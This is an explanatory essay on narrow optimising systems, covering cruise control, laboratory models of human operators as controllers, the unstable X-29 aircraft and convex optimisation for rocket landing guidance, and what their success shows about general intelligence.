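# Narrow optimising systems and what their success shows about general intelligence

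## What a narrow optimising system is, and the question it raises

A narrow optimising system is a device or program that does one well-specified job, such as holding a speed, steering a rocket or playing a board game, by making some measurable quantity as small or as large as it can. Some of these systems outperform every person at their one job but can do nothing else. People can do many jobs moderately well and learn new ones, a breadth usually called general intelligence. Researchers disagree about what the success of narrow systems shows about general intelligence.

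### Cruise control

A car's cruise control is about as simple as such a system gets. Chrysler offered it as an option on the Imperial from 1958. Caltech's *Cruise control* describes a device that repeats three steps: it senses the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver has set, and adjusts the fuel flow to reduce the difference.

Control engineers call the car the *plant*, meaning the physical thing under control. The *controller* turns measurements of the plant into commands to it. Here it is a small electronic unit, but a driver with a foot on the pedal is also a controller. *Feedback* means repeatedly comparing what was measured with what was wanted and correcting the commands accordingly. The *objective* is the quantity the designers want to minimise or maximise, here the gap between the set speed and the actual speed.

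Course slides by Lian (2022) use a car's speed to quantify how much feedback helps. With its throttle fixed at the opening that holds 65 miles per hour on a level road, the car slows by 5 miles per hour on a 1 per cent grade and by 10 on a 2 per cent grade. With strong feedback, at a gain of 100 (the factor that converts error into throttle), the error on either grade is about 0.1 per cent, less than a tenth of a mile per hour. Weak feedback on its own is much less useful. At a gain of 1, the car runs about 10 per cent slow on either grade, which is worse than the fixed throttle on the 1 per cent grade but better on the 2 per cent grade. It runs 9 per cent slow even on a level road, because a controller that opens the throttle in proportion to the error needs some error to keep it open.

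The standard cure is a second term. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, give the rule, which in its two-term form is

u = kₚe + kᵢ∫e dt

where u is the command to the throttle, e is the set speed minus the measured speed, and kₚ and kᵢ are gains that the designers choose. The first term responds to the present error and the second adds up past error. A short argument shows why adding up works. Suppose the car settles at a steady speed with some error left over. The integral then goes on growing, so the throttle command goes on changing, and the car has not settled after all. If the system settles, it settles at zero error. Nothing in the argument depends on the weight of the car, and the Caltech simulation bears this out: cars whose masses differ by a factor of three all reach the set speed within about five seconds.

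Gains that are too high make the speed oscillate, and can make the whole system unstable. The throttle also cannot open further than fully open. A limit like this, which any solution has to respect, is called a *constraint*. In Åström and Murray's simplified model of a car at 20 metres per second, full throttle just balances gravity on a slope of about six degrees (calculated from their figures). On anything steeper, the car slows down whatever the controller commands. The range of slopes, loads and speeds for which engineers designed and tested the device is its *operating envelope*. A stopped lorry ahead is outside this envelope in a stronger sense, because the basic device senses only speed and cannot detect the lorry.

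Much of industry runs on controllers that use this kind of rule and do nothing anyone would be tempted to call thinking. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refineries, chemical works and paper mills, which found that 97 per cent used this rule or a close relative with a third term for the error's rate of change. In another survey, of more than a hundred boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, 94.4 per cent of the controllers used the plain two-term version, which does not predict what the plant will do next.

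### Bounded tasks

Cruise control works because engineers fixed its objective, inputs, available actions and range of conditions before the car left the factory. A task with all four fixed in advance is a *bounded task*. The driver can choose the speed but cannot change the objective to, for example, reducing fuel costs.

Holding an aircraft at a set altitude passes this test easily. The objective is to minimise deviation from that altitude, the inputs are a few instrument readings, and the actions are moving the control surfaces and changing the thrust. The designers also know the speeds and weights at which the aircraft will fly.

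Landing a rocket upright is much harder, but it is still a bounded task. Engineers can write down the objective (touch down on a given spot, almost at rest, using as little propellant as possible), the measurements, the limits on thrust and the range of winds. How difficult a task is and whether it is bounded are separate questions, and people who call a feat impressive are often thinking only of its difficulty.

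Parts of running an airline are bounded problems, but the whole is not. Given a timetable, a fleet and a set of rules, assigning aircraft to routes is a well-posed mathematical problem, and *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* notes that companies routinely solve planning problems of this type with millions of variables. For the airline as a whole, one could set profit as the objective, but it would still be open over what period to measure it and how far safety margins or labour relations could be sacrificed for it. The relevant inputs might include a rumour about a competitor. The possible actions include some that nobody has listed yet, such as buying that competitor, and the conditions include pandemics and volcanic ash.

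In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade the complexity of an agent's goals from level 1, a single aim pursued directly, to level 5, where the agent can generate its own goals and interpret underspecified ones. They put AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, at level 2 because it pursues one aim through a complicated sequence of moves. They put a Waymo driverless car at level 4 because it must balance safety, speed and passenger comfort while reaching its destination. Running an airline seems to require level 5.

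The Waymo case also shows that "fixed conditions" is the weakest part of the definition. Engineers can completely specify a car's sensors and controls, but nobody can list everything that might happen on a public road. The "fixed" conditions are often just the ones the designers assumed, so a task can turn out to be less bounded than its specification.

### Searching, steering, and neither

The word "optimising" covers two different activities, and Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), thinks that treating them as one leads to mistakes. Demski starts from a measure proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, by which an optimising process is more powerful the smaller the target it hits in a large space of possibilities. But "space of possibilities" can mean two things.

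In what Demski calls selection, the process can actually try the candidates it chooses among. For example, a search program proposes numerical settings for a neural network, scores the result, and repeats this many times before outputting the best settings it has found. Trying a bad candidate uses up only computing time, because it does not spoil the others and only the final output counts.

Control means steering, as a heat-seeking missile does in Demski's example. The missile has sensors and can change course, but it flies only once, so it cannot try a path and then take it back. The paths it does not take remain hypothetical, and each correction changes which later corrections are possible.

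That difference affects how we measure success. Comparing a search program's winning candidate with a random one gives a fairly objective measure, but the measure for a controller depends on what we imagine in its place, such as a missile that flies straight on or one with a human pilot. Any claim that a machine outperforms people by a certain margin has the same problem, because somebody had to choose the baseline.

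Selection and control also nest inside each other. Chess is a control problem, since every move counts and none can be taken back, but a chess program chooses each move by searching through many possibilities. Designers often find a good controller by selection, for instance by training a neural network on thousands of simulated runs before it moves a real robot. This kind of search is only as good as the model it uses, whereas the controller acts in the real world. Demski tries several ways to define the distinction exactly. The most promising is that only the end result matters in selection, while every outcome along the way matters in control. Evolution is a counterexample, because it is clearly selection but happens live in the real world. Selection and control are probably two loose clusters, with no exact line between them.

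Some devices do neither. Demski quotes the example of a bottle cap from an essay on mesa-optimisation, the possibility that training a system produces an optimiser inside it. A bottle cap holds water in very well because its designers optimised its shape, but the cap itself optimises nothing. The fixed throttle in Lian's example is similar. Somebody worked out the best opening for a level road, but the throttle optimises nothing after that, so it fails on even a slight hill.

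The essay on mesa-optimisation reserves the word "optimiser" for systems that search internally for options scoring high on an objective they explicitly represent. Cruise control does not qualify either, since it computes a throttle opening from a formula without comparing alternatives. Demski finds this definition too restrictive because it also excludes much more powerful controllers, and the wider usage is more natural for engineering cases. Still, the bottle cap raises a doubt that applies to all these devices, because their success depends partly on what they compute as they run and partly on the general intelligence of the people who chose their objectives, modelled the systems they control and set their gains.

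### How general is general?

A working definition of general intelligence that fits most of the recent literature is the capacity to do well, or learn to do well, on a wide range of tasks, including unforeseen ones. On this definition, "narrow" and "general" are two ends of a scale.

The best-known attempt to lay out the scale is Google DeepMind's *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which sorts AI systems on a grid. One axis is performance relative to adults who have the skill in question. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "expert" the 90th, "exceptional" the 99th, and "superhuman" means better than everyone. The other axis is generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance. The paper classes Stockfish, a chess engine, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as superhuman and narrow.

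The grid is a poor guide to the machines that have outperformed people the longest. It places a pocket calculator at the lowest level of performance, "No AI", next to compilers, even though the calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Cruise control and many autopilots would presumably belong there too.

It also has only two columns for generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report the objection as a criticism of a binary scheme. That is fair to the grid but less so to the definition behind it, since a range of tasks can obviously be wider or narrower. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) patches the grid with a middle column, "Broad". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose a separate scale with six levels:

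| Level | What the system can do | Systems they place there |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | None |
| G.1 | One task, with no carry-over even to close neighbours | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A family of related tasks with a common structure | Waymo car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that draw on different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive work | None |
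| G.5 | Every human cognitive task | None |

The two language models in the table are old. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* described general-purpose systems as matching or exceeding experts on a wide range of benchmarks. It also called their abilities "jagged" because their performance varies so much from task to task.

*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) gives a practical test for the lower end of the scale, by which a system is narrow if people typically have to reprogram or reconfigure it whenever the context or the specification changes a little. Cruise control copes with the addition of a trailer, which is within its operating range. Keeping a set distance from the car in front is a small change for a human driver, but the device needs a new sensor and a new control law to do it.

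None of this yields a single number that ranks a chess engine, a dog and an accountant. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that any such number would be arbitrary, because there are endlessly many goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a profile instead. They would score a system on ten faculties, including perception, memory and reasoning, and compare each score with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would measure response speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware. That measurement could matter more than the profile when comparing people with controllers.

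### Four claims

A system can therefore stand at the very top for performance and close to the bottom for generality. What the first fact shows about general intelligence is the point in dispute, and there are four claims about it:

- Narrow success is a step towards general intelligence.
- Narrow success shows nothing about general intelligence.
- Narrow success shows that generality is unnecessary, or that it was an illusion to begin with.
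- Narrow success shows that human performance is a poor yardstick for intelligence.

The second claim is incompatible with the first and the third. The fourth could be true alongside any of the others.

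## Laboratory measurements of people as controllers

A driver who holds a car at a steady speed does the same job as cruise control, so an engineer might hope to describe the driver with the same kind of equation. W. Crowley and Sylvia Skan, writing for the Aeronautical Research Committee before the Second World War, thought it almost impossible to describe a pilot this way. They argued that pilots would change the laws they flew by when they moved to another aircraft, perhaps without noticing, and that there were too many possible laws to analyse. In *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, McRuer and Krendel (1974) quote this objection and accept that pilots change their methods, but show that the changes follow a pattern.

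Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer in England, made the first measurements during the Second World War, when he studied people steering a power-driven gun. He hoped to find a roughly linear relation between the aiming error and the movement of the hand, because engineers already had a good theory of linear automatic controllers. The US Navy and Air Force paid for similar work on pilots after the war, and by 1957 researchers had enough data to publish models for predicting how a person would control a given system.

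### Keeping a pointer centred

In the basic experiment, a person watches a pointer on a screen and moves a small stick to keep it on a fixed line while a random-looking signal pushes it away. The screen shows only the error, which is the distance between the pointer and the line, so the person cannot see where the signal is heading. The experimenters record the error and the stick movement and look for an equation that predicts the movement from the error. Then they change how the stick affects the pointer and measure again.

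McRuer and Krendel print recordings from a professional instructor pilot. When the stick set the pointer's speed, the trace of the pilot's hand looked like the error trace, rescaled and delayed by 0.14 seconds. This is proportional control, the first term of the cruise-control rule, with a delay. When the stick set the pointer's acceleration, the same pilot responded mainly to how fast the error was changing, and the delay tripled.

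| What the stick sets | Real example | What the hand mainly follows | Effective delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Controlling a car's speed | Accumulated past error | 0.18 s |
| Speed | Steering a car at moderate speed | Present error | 0.14 s |
| Speed, after a lag | Banking a conventional aircraft | Error and its rate of change | 0.16 s |
| Acceleration | Turning a spacecraft with its damper off | Rate of change of the error | 0.43 s |
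| Speed of a pointer that runs away by itself | Holding an aircraft's heading with the rudder | Present error | 0.07 s |
| The same, after a lag | Pitching an unstable aircraft | Error and its rate of change | 0.20 s |

*Effective delay* here means the time between a change in the plant and the controller's response to it. McRuer and Krendel estimated it by sliding one trace over another until the two matched by eye. The figure in the top row comes from a different, relatively untrained person. A value as short as 0.07 seconds is too uncertain to rely on heavily, but the general pattern that people take longer when they have to judge how fast an error is changing is more believable.

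The pilot's rule differs from row to row, but the combination of pilot and plant hardly does. This is the *crossover model*:

YₚY_c = ω_c·e^(−τs)/s

Yₚ describes the person and Y_c the plant, so their product describes everything between the error on the screen and the resulting movement of the pointer. Multiplying by s takes a signal's rate of change, and dividing by s adds the signal up over time. The factor e^(−τs) delays a signal by τ seconds, the effective delay. The pointer moves back at a speed equal to the crossover frequency, ω_c, times the error τ seconds earlier, so ω_c sets how strongly person and plant together respond to an error. If the plant adds up its input over time, the person only has to multiply the error by a constant. If it does not, the person does the adding, and if it adds up twice, the person cancels one of the two by responding to the error's rate of change. For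 the two unstable plants, the match holds only at frequencies above the rate at which the pointer runs away.

In the model, delay limits ω_c, and a lower ω_c means larger errors. The loop becomes unstable when ω_c·τ reaches π/2, so a delay of 0.14 seconds caps ω_c at about 11 radians per second, and a delay of 0.43 seconds caps it at less than 4. A device with a delay of 0.01 seconds could go above 150. When ω_c is 5 radians per second, the error in following a target that weaves once every twelve or thirteen seconds is about a tenth of the target's movement, and doubling ω_c halves that error.

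Some of the hand's movement fits no equation of this kind. Engineers call it the *remnant* and treat it as noise that the person adds to the loop.

### Plants that run away

An upright broomstick is unstable because a small tilt grows exponentially unless somebody corrects it. Engineers describe the speed of this growth with two measures that are easy to confuse. The time constant is the time a tilt takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.72. The doubling time is 0.69 times the time constant.

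Jex, McDonnell and Phatak built a test around such instability in 1966, the *critical tracking task*. The person tries to keep a pointer centred while the apparatus makes it run away faster and faster, and the score is the rate at which the person loses control. Allen, Hogue and Parseghian, in *Control of Unstable Systems*, list this test among simulator, flight and laboratory studies that go back to 1954. They also include a version mounted in a car to detect drunk drivers. These are the limits they draw from the list, with the doubling times worked out from their time constants:

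| Operator | Shortest time constant | Shortest time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 0.5 s | 0.35 s |
| Well practised | 0.3 s | 0.21 s |
| Ultimate limit with a steering wheel | 0.2 s | 0.14 s |
| Ultimate limit with a stiff aircraft stick | 0.15 s | 0.10 s |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than three, and replacing the steering wheel with a stiff stick accounts for some of the difference. Anyone who says that a machine beats "the human limit" therefore has to specify which person and which control device they mean.

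A little algebra shows why there is a limit at all. Suppose that a deviation x grows at a rate p, which is one divided by the time constant, and that a controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation it saw τ seconds ago:

dx/dt = p·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

The gain k has to be larger than p, or the correction cannot outpace the growth. If k is too large, the controller overcorrects for a deviation that has since changed, and the swings get bigger. The borderline is a steady oscillation at some frequency ω. Putting one into the equation gives k·cos(ωτ) = p and k·sin(ωτ) = ω, and dividing the second by the first gives

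tan(ωτ)/(ωτ) = 1/(pτ)

The tangent of an angle between zero and a quarter-turn is larger than the angle, so the left side is above 1. A usable range of gains therefore exists only if pτ is below 1. At pτ = 0.5, the controller can use any gain from p to about 2.5p. At 0.9 the top of the range is 1.17p, and at 1 no gain works.

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, p must stay below 5 per second, so the time constant must be longer than 0.2 seconds and the deviation must take more than about 0.14 seconds to double. This agrees exactly with the measured limit for a steering wheel, though partly by luck, since 0.2 seconds is a round figure for human delay. If people control a stiff stick proportionally, their limit of 0.15 seconds implies a delay shorter than that. The delay of 0.07 seconds in the pilot's recordings would in theory allow control of a deviation that doubles every 0.05 seconds, but the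 limits that Allen and colleagues report fall far short of that. Perhaps the delay lengthens on faster plants. People may also fail before they reach the theoretical limit, because the range of workable gains near it is so narrow that their own noise is enough to make them lose control.

A proportional controller that also responds to the rate of change can, in theory, work up to pτ = 2. But people seem to take longer to respond this way, so they may gain little from it.

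This calculation does not depend on what the controller is made of, so an electronic device that used the same rule after the same delay would fail at the same point.

### The X-29 and Bode's integral

The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992. Its designers put the centre of lift ahead of the centre of gravity. This avoids the weight and downward push of a conventional tail, but any upward movement of the nose then reinforces itself.

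The control engineer Gunter Stein used the X-29 as a main example in *Respect the Unstable*, a 1989 lecture on the limits of control. The printed version (Stein, 2003) puts the aircraft's growth rate at up to 6 per second in some flight conditions and compares flying it by hand to balancing a stick one foot long. A deviation growing at that rate doubles in about 0.12 seconds. With a human delay of 0.2 seconds, pτ is 1.2, so proportional control by hand fails. The best laboratory results with a stiff stick are marginally better than the X-29 would require, but they come from practised people giving full attention to one simple plant. Stein did not expect a pilot to manage without automatic help, "at least for very long".

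Automatic controllers found the X-29 difficult too, and Stein explains why with a result by Hendrik Bode. Feedback reduces the effect of some disturbances and enlarges the effect of others. Let S(ω) be the factor by which it multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω, so that values below 1 are improvements. For a plant with a single unstable growth rate p, *Bode's integral* is

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = πp, taken over all frequencies from zero up

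For a stable loop the right side is zero, so any improvement at one frequency causes an equal amount of worsening at others. Stein compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but can't get rid of it. With an unstable plant, the total worsening is larger than the total improvement. Both results hold for every linear controller that stabilises the plant, provided the loop's response fades quickly enough at high frequencies.

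One might try to spread the dirt thinly over an enormous range of frequencies. The trouble is that real hardware behaves as intended only up to a certain frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth. He put it at 40 radians per second for the X-29. If the aircraft is to perform well up to 3 radians per second, the lowest possible peak of S is then

exp((6π + 3)/40) ≈ 1.7

So at some frequencies the controller must amplify disturbances by at least 70 per cent. Stein's idealised design had a phase margin (a standard allowance for extra lag in the loop) of 35 degrees, but military rules required 45. Several design teams had tried to do better and argued heatedly before they accepted that the limits were real. The aircraft flew only because it received an exemption from the rules.

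Stein gives a person's available bandwidth as 10 to 15 radians per second. With those figures, the same formula for the X-29 gives a peak of between 3.5 and 6.6, even if no range of good performance is required. By this estimate, the aircraft's electronics had just enough bandwidth, at roughly three or four times a person's.

That ratio is rough. At NASA in 2025, Grauer re-examined the case in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, using detailed models of the aircraft. Growth rates in these models reach 5.18 per second, a doubling time of 0.13 seconds. Grauer confirms the figure of 40 radians per second but explains it differently. Stein attributed the limit to the flexing of the airframe and the sampling rate of the computers, whereas Grauer attributes it to the actuators that move the control surfaces, in combination with the control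 law. In the model Grauer studied most closely, adding a stage that responds to rates of change raised the available bandwidth from about 25 to 40 radians per second, so the bandwidth depends partly on the design of the controller, which Stein had denied. Grauer concludes that Stein's method is useful for insight but too imprecise for designing a controller.

In one of the most unstable conditions in the same models, an extra delay of about 0.04 seconds would have made the loop unstable (calculated from Grauer's phase margin and crossover frequency). In McRuer and Krendel's recordings, the pilot's delay was more than three times as long on a much easier task.

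People can fly an unstable aircraft if it diverges slowly enough. Stein mentions the Wright brothers' aeroplane as an exception to the old practice of making aircraft stable, and its pilots had no automatic controls. In 1901, two years before the first powered flight, Wilbur Wright told engineers that the other unsolved problems were minor compared with balancing and steering. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate of the instability. By this rule, a person can comfortably control an aircraft whose divergence takes about half a second or longer to double. The X-29 diverges several times faster than that.

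### When the plant changes

People do much better when the plant itself changes. Weir and Phatak (1967), in *Model of Human Operator Response to Step Transitions in Controlled Element Dynamics*, analysed recordings by Jerome Elkind and colleagues in which the stick's effect on a pointer changed suddenly and without warning. In some runs, only the strength of the effect changed. In others, the stick switched from setting the pointer's position to setting its acceleration, or pushing it one way now moved the pointer the other way. People adapted within about three seconds. In other experiments, they adapted in two to three seconds even when they had not consciously noticed a change.

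A basic cruise control would never recover from a reversal, because nothing in its rule could detect one. If its throttle connection worked backwards, it would close the throttle when the car slowed, which would slow the car further, until the throttle was fully closed.

Weir and Phatak divide the human response to a change in the plant into phases. At first the person keeps using the old rule, although it no longer suits the plant. They then make a few large, all-or-nothing stick movements that reduce the error almost as fast as possible. Finally, they settle into the rule that suits the new plant.

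When the new plant was unstable, people lost control in about half the runs, even though the growth rates in the published examples were only 0.2 to 1.3 per second. The display may be partly responsible, because the error could run off the edge of the screen and the person then had to guess it. The sample was also small, with only eight successful runs of this type.

Allen and colleagues warn that their measured limits are too optimistic for anyone taken by surprise. Their example is a car whose rear wheels lock under braking. They calculate a time constant of 0.24 to 0.30 seconds, right at the limit for well-practised people, and in their model a driver who keeps steering as before cannot stabilise the car, however strongly they respond. In laboratory experiments, people typically take between half a second and three seconds to detect a sudden change in a simple plant. At a time constant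 of 0.3 seconds, a deviation grows fivefold in half a second. In three seconds it would grow about 22,000 times, so the car would already have spun. The driver's one advantage is that the car is slowing down, so control has to last only until it stops.

Adaptation is not necessarily a sign of general intelligence, because an algorithm can imitate it. *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (Tohidi and Yildiz, 2022) describes a model that adjusts itself so that pilot and plant together keep behaving like the crossover model when the plant is uncertain, and compares its predictions with data from people. Engineers can therefore build at least some of this flexibility into a narrow system if they know roughly what kinds of change to expect. The people in the older experiments did not face completely unforeseen conditions either, since many had trained on the task and the plants came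 from a small set.

### What the machine's lead consists of

The rule a controller follows seems to account for little of the machine's advantage in these tasks. Grauer's textbook design for a robust automatic controller is a loop whose response falls in inverse proportion to frequency around the crossover frequency, and practised people produce the same response without being told to.

How much speed matters depends on the plant. It is decisive on the X-29, but if a deviation takes ten seconds to double, a human delay of 0.2 seconds gives pτ of about 0.014, which is too small to be an obstacle. When a machine holds a slow plant better than a person does, most of its lead must come from steadiness. It is steadier partly because it lacks the remnant that these experiments measure in people, and partly because it is not subject to lapses of attention over a long flight. The experiments are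 less informative about such lapses, because the standard version has people concentrate on a single control task.

The pointer task also gives people little chance to use foresight, because the signal looks random and the screen shows only the error. A drone pilot on a familiar course can anticipate the next gate. McRuer and Krendel describe people doing more than correcting errors when a display shows the target's own movement or when that movement nearly repeats. The experimenters also chose the objective, the display and the stick. A pilot whose real aircraft is becoming hard to control can slow down, turn back or land somewhere else, and a score for keeping a pointer centred measures none of the judgement behind those decisions.

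## Rocket landing as an optimisation problem

Suppose a rocket is falling straight down at 100 metres per second. Its engine, once lit, accelerates it upwards at 20 m/s², while gravity pulls it down at 9.81 m/s². The rocket has to reach zero speed just as it reaches the ground, and the only decision is when to light the engine. For simplicity, the example ignores air resistance and the mass the rocket loses as it burns propellant.

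With the engine on, the rocket slows at 20 − 9.81 = 10.19 m/s². Anything that slows from a speed v at a steady rate a stops after a distance of v²/2a, so the engine has to light at a height of

100² / (2 × 10.19) ≈ 491 m

If it lights 0.25 seconds late, the rocket first falls another 25.3 metres and speeds up to 102.45 m/s. That leaves 465.4 metres for braking. The speed at the ground follows from

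v² = 102.45² − 2 × 10.19 × 465.4 ≈ 1,010

and comes to about 32 m/s, or 115 kilometres per hour.

Lighting the engine 0.25 seconds early is hardly better. The rocket stops 48 metres up and, if the engine cannot throttle down, starts to climb again. If the engine shuts off at that point, the rocket falls 48 metres and hits the ground at about 31 m/s. Lars Blackmore describes the same difficulty with SpaceX's Falcon 9 in *Autonomous Precision Landing of Space Rockets* (2016). The Falcon 9's lower stage, which flies back and lands upright after each launch, has to reach zero velocity at exactly zero altitude, because throttling a large engine down to a hover is difficult and every second of hovering wastes propellant.

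Timing alone cannot produce a soft landing. For the rocket in the example to touch down at 2 m/s or less, its engine could light no more than about a millisecond late. A pilot's reaction delay of 0.2 seconds would cause an impact at 28 m/s, unless the pilot anticipated the right moment. If the engine had enough spare thrust to reach 21.1 m/s² instead of 20, it could light a quarter of a second late and still stop the rocket in time. The guidance computer therefore has to keep recalculating how much thrust the rocket needs from wherever it is.

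### The full problem

*Powered descent* is the last part of a landing, when the vehicle slows itself with its engines. *Powered-descent guidance* is the calculation of a path for it in three dimensions. The version that made modern precision landing possible came from work on Mars landers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Blackmore, Açikmeşe and Scharf (2010), in *Minimum-Landing-Error Powered-Descent Guidance for Mars Landing Using Convex Optimization*, set it out in full. The objective is to use as little propellant as possible, which means minimising

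∫‖T‖ dt

where T is the thrust, an arrow with a direction and a strength, and ‖T‖ is its strength. The solver has to choose T for every moment of the flight, and also how long the flight lasts. Its choices must satisfy these conditions:

| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| Motion | r̈ = g + T/m |
| Loss of mass | ṁ = −α‖T‖ |
| Thrust limits | ρ₁ ≤ ‖T‖ ≤ ρ₂ |
| Glide slope | height ≥ tan γ × horizontal distance to the landing point |
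| Pointing | angle between T and the vertical ≤ θ |
| Propellant | final mass ≥ mass of the empty lander |
| Touchdown | at the target, at rest |

Here r is the lander's position, r̈ its acceleration, g gravity and m the lander's mass. The constant α is the mass of propellant the engine burns per second for each newton of thrust. The glide-slope condition keeps the lander inside a cone above the landing point, so that its path does not skim the terrain or pass through the ground.

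A later paper, *Lossless Convexification of Powered-Descent Guidance with Non-Convex Thrust Bound and Pointing Constraints* (Carson, Açıkmeşe and Blackmore, 2011), added the pointing limit because a lander that navigates by camera has to keep the ground in view. In its simulated Mars landing without the limit, the path that used the least propellant needed 200.1 kilograms and took 44.6 seconds. Holding the thrust within 45 degrees of the vertical raised these figures to 222.3 kilograms and 57.3 seconds.

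The model treats the lander as a point, holds gravity constant and leaves out the atmosphere. These simplifications are reasonable on Mars, but leaving out the atmosphere is not reasonable on Earth.

### Why a minimum thrust causes trouble

A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A solid ball is convex, but a hollow one is not. An optimisation problem is convex if its permitted solutions form a convex set and the quantity to minimise is bowl-shaped over that set. In a convex problem, a solution that cannot be improved by small changes is the best overall. In a non-convex problem, a solver may stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

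The lower thrust limit makes the landing problem non-convex. Once lit, a lander's engines cannot throttle below a certain level (4,972 newtons in Blackmore and colleagues' example), so the permitted thrusts form a ball with a hole in the middle. The engines can push with 4,972 newtons to the left or to the right, but the average of those two thrusts is zero, which is not possible.

General-purpose solvers can be applied to such problems, but they are not guaranteed to find the best path, or to find any path within a set time. A lander needs both guarantees because, as Blackmore points out, it will crash if its computer finds no workable path in time, and it may run out of propellant and crash if the path is wasteful.

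### Filling the hole

Behçet Açıkmeşe and Scott Ploen published a way round the problem in 2007, now known as *lossless convexification*. They introduced an extra variable Γ, called a *slack variable*, and put it in place of ‖T‖ in the objective and in the equation for the loss of mass. The thrust limits then become

‖T‖ ≤ Γ and ρ₁ ≤ Γ ≤ ρ₂

Γ is the thrust that sets how fast the lander burns propellant, and ‖T‖ is the thrust it produces. In a real engine the two are equal. The relaxed problem allows Γ to be larger than ‖T‖, so the lander could, for instance, burn propellant at the rate for 4,972 newtons while producing no thrust. This fills the hole in the set of permitted thrusts. The permitted combinations of T and Γ form a cone with its tip cut off, which is convex.

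Every solution of the original problem is also a solution of the relaxed one, so the relaxed optimum costs no more propellant than the original. The worry is that it might be cheaper because it cheats. The proof that it never cheats uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem about optimal control. Along with an optimal path come multipliers, which measure how much a small change in position, velocity or mass would be worth at each moment. The optimal thrust must always make an expression called the Hamiltonian as large as possible, and thrust appears in it only as

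λᵥ · T/m

where λᵥ is the multiplier for velocity. If λᵥ is not zero, the largest value comes from pointing T along λᵥ and making it as strong as the relaxed problem allows, so that ‖T‖ = Γ. The lander then uses all the thrust it pays for.

It remains to show that λᵥ is not zero for any length of time. In this model nothing but the glide slope depends on position, so away from the edge of the cone the multiplier for position is a constant, λᵣ, and

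λᵥ(t) = a − λᵣt

for some constant a. A quantity that changes in a straight line like this is zero either for a single instant at most or for the whole flight. If it were zero for the whole flight, λᵣ would have to be zero too. The multiplier for mass, which must end at zero and changes only when λᵥ is not zero, would also vanish, and the remaining conditions would then force the weight on propellant to zero. The principle does not allow all of these to be zero together. So the lander could cheat for an instant at most, which has no effect on its path. A real engine can fly the relaxed optimum, and no solution of the original problem beats it.

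The same reasoning shows that the thrust is always at its minimum or its maximum. A rocket uses the least fuel when it brakes hard for as short a time as possible, much like the one that lights its engine at 491 metres.

The 2007 proof holds only if the path stays off the edge of the glide-slope cone. Blackmore and colleagues extended it to paths that touch the edge once, and all the Mars landings they computed met this condition. They could also construct cases in which the lander travels along the edge for a while. The proof does not cover these cases, although the solutions still respected the thrust limits.

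Even when the conditions for an optimum are known, computing a path that meets them can be hard. *An Explainer*, an online commentary on the 2007 paper, reports an abandoned attempt to compute the path directly from Pontryagin's conditions. Several standard solvers either stopped with errors or returned paths that missed the required end points. The convex version avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on a good first guess.

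### From equations to a bounded computation

One obstacle is left, because dividing thrust by a changing mass makes the equations non-linear. Açıkmeşe and Ploen removed it with new variables: u = T/m, σ = Γ/m and z = ln m. The equations become

r̈ = g + u and ż = −ασ

which are both linear. In exchange, the thrust limits now depend on mass:

ρ₁e^(−z) ≤ σ ≤ ρ₂e^(−z)

The upper limit is not convex in these variables, so Blackmore and colleagues replace the exponentials with the first few terms of their Taylor series, expanded around the mass the lander would have if it had burned at full thrust since the start. Unlike the relaxation, this step is an approximation, but it is safe because the new limits are slightly stricter than the real ones, by at most about 0.1 per cent of full thrust in the Mars example below (calculated from its figures).

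Finally, they divide the flight into short time steps and impose the conditions at each one, which gives a *second-order cone program*. Its objective and equations are linear, and each of its other conditions is either linear or requires the length of a vector to stay below a linear expression. Fast solvers for these programs, called interior-point methods, already existed. These methods find a solution whenever one exists, and engineers can calculate before the flight the maximum number of iterations needed for any chosen accuracy.

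The limit applies to one program with a fixed flight time. To find the best flight time, the computer solves a series of programs, narrowing the range as it goes. This search works if the quantity being minimised has a single lowest point as the flight time varies. Blackmore and colleagues did not prove that it does. They tested the version used for out-of-reach targets on 100 random cases, and its flight times were at most 1.8 per cent off.

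The worked example is a lander that weighs 1,905 kilograms, including 400 kilograms of propellant. It starts 1,500 metres above Mars and about two kilometres to the side of its target, falling at 75 m/s and moving away from the target at 100 m/s. The computed path takes 78.4 seconds and uses 399.4 kilograms of propellant, so the target is only just within reach. The calculation took 14.3 seconds on a laptop, which is far too slow to do during the descent.

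### When the target is out of reach

In a second run, the lander also had a sideways speed of 40 m/s. It now needed at least 414 kilograms of propellant to reach the target, 14 more than it carried. The 2007 method would only have shown that no solution existed, although the lander could still have landed safely elsewhere.

Blackmore and colleagues deal with this in two stages. The computer first finds the smallest possible distance between the landing point and the target. It then looks for the path that uses the least propellant among those that land within that distance. In the example, the lander touches down safely 404 metres from the target with its tanks empty.

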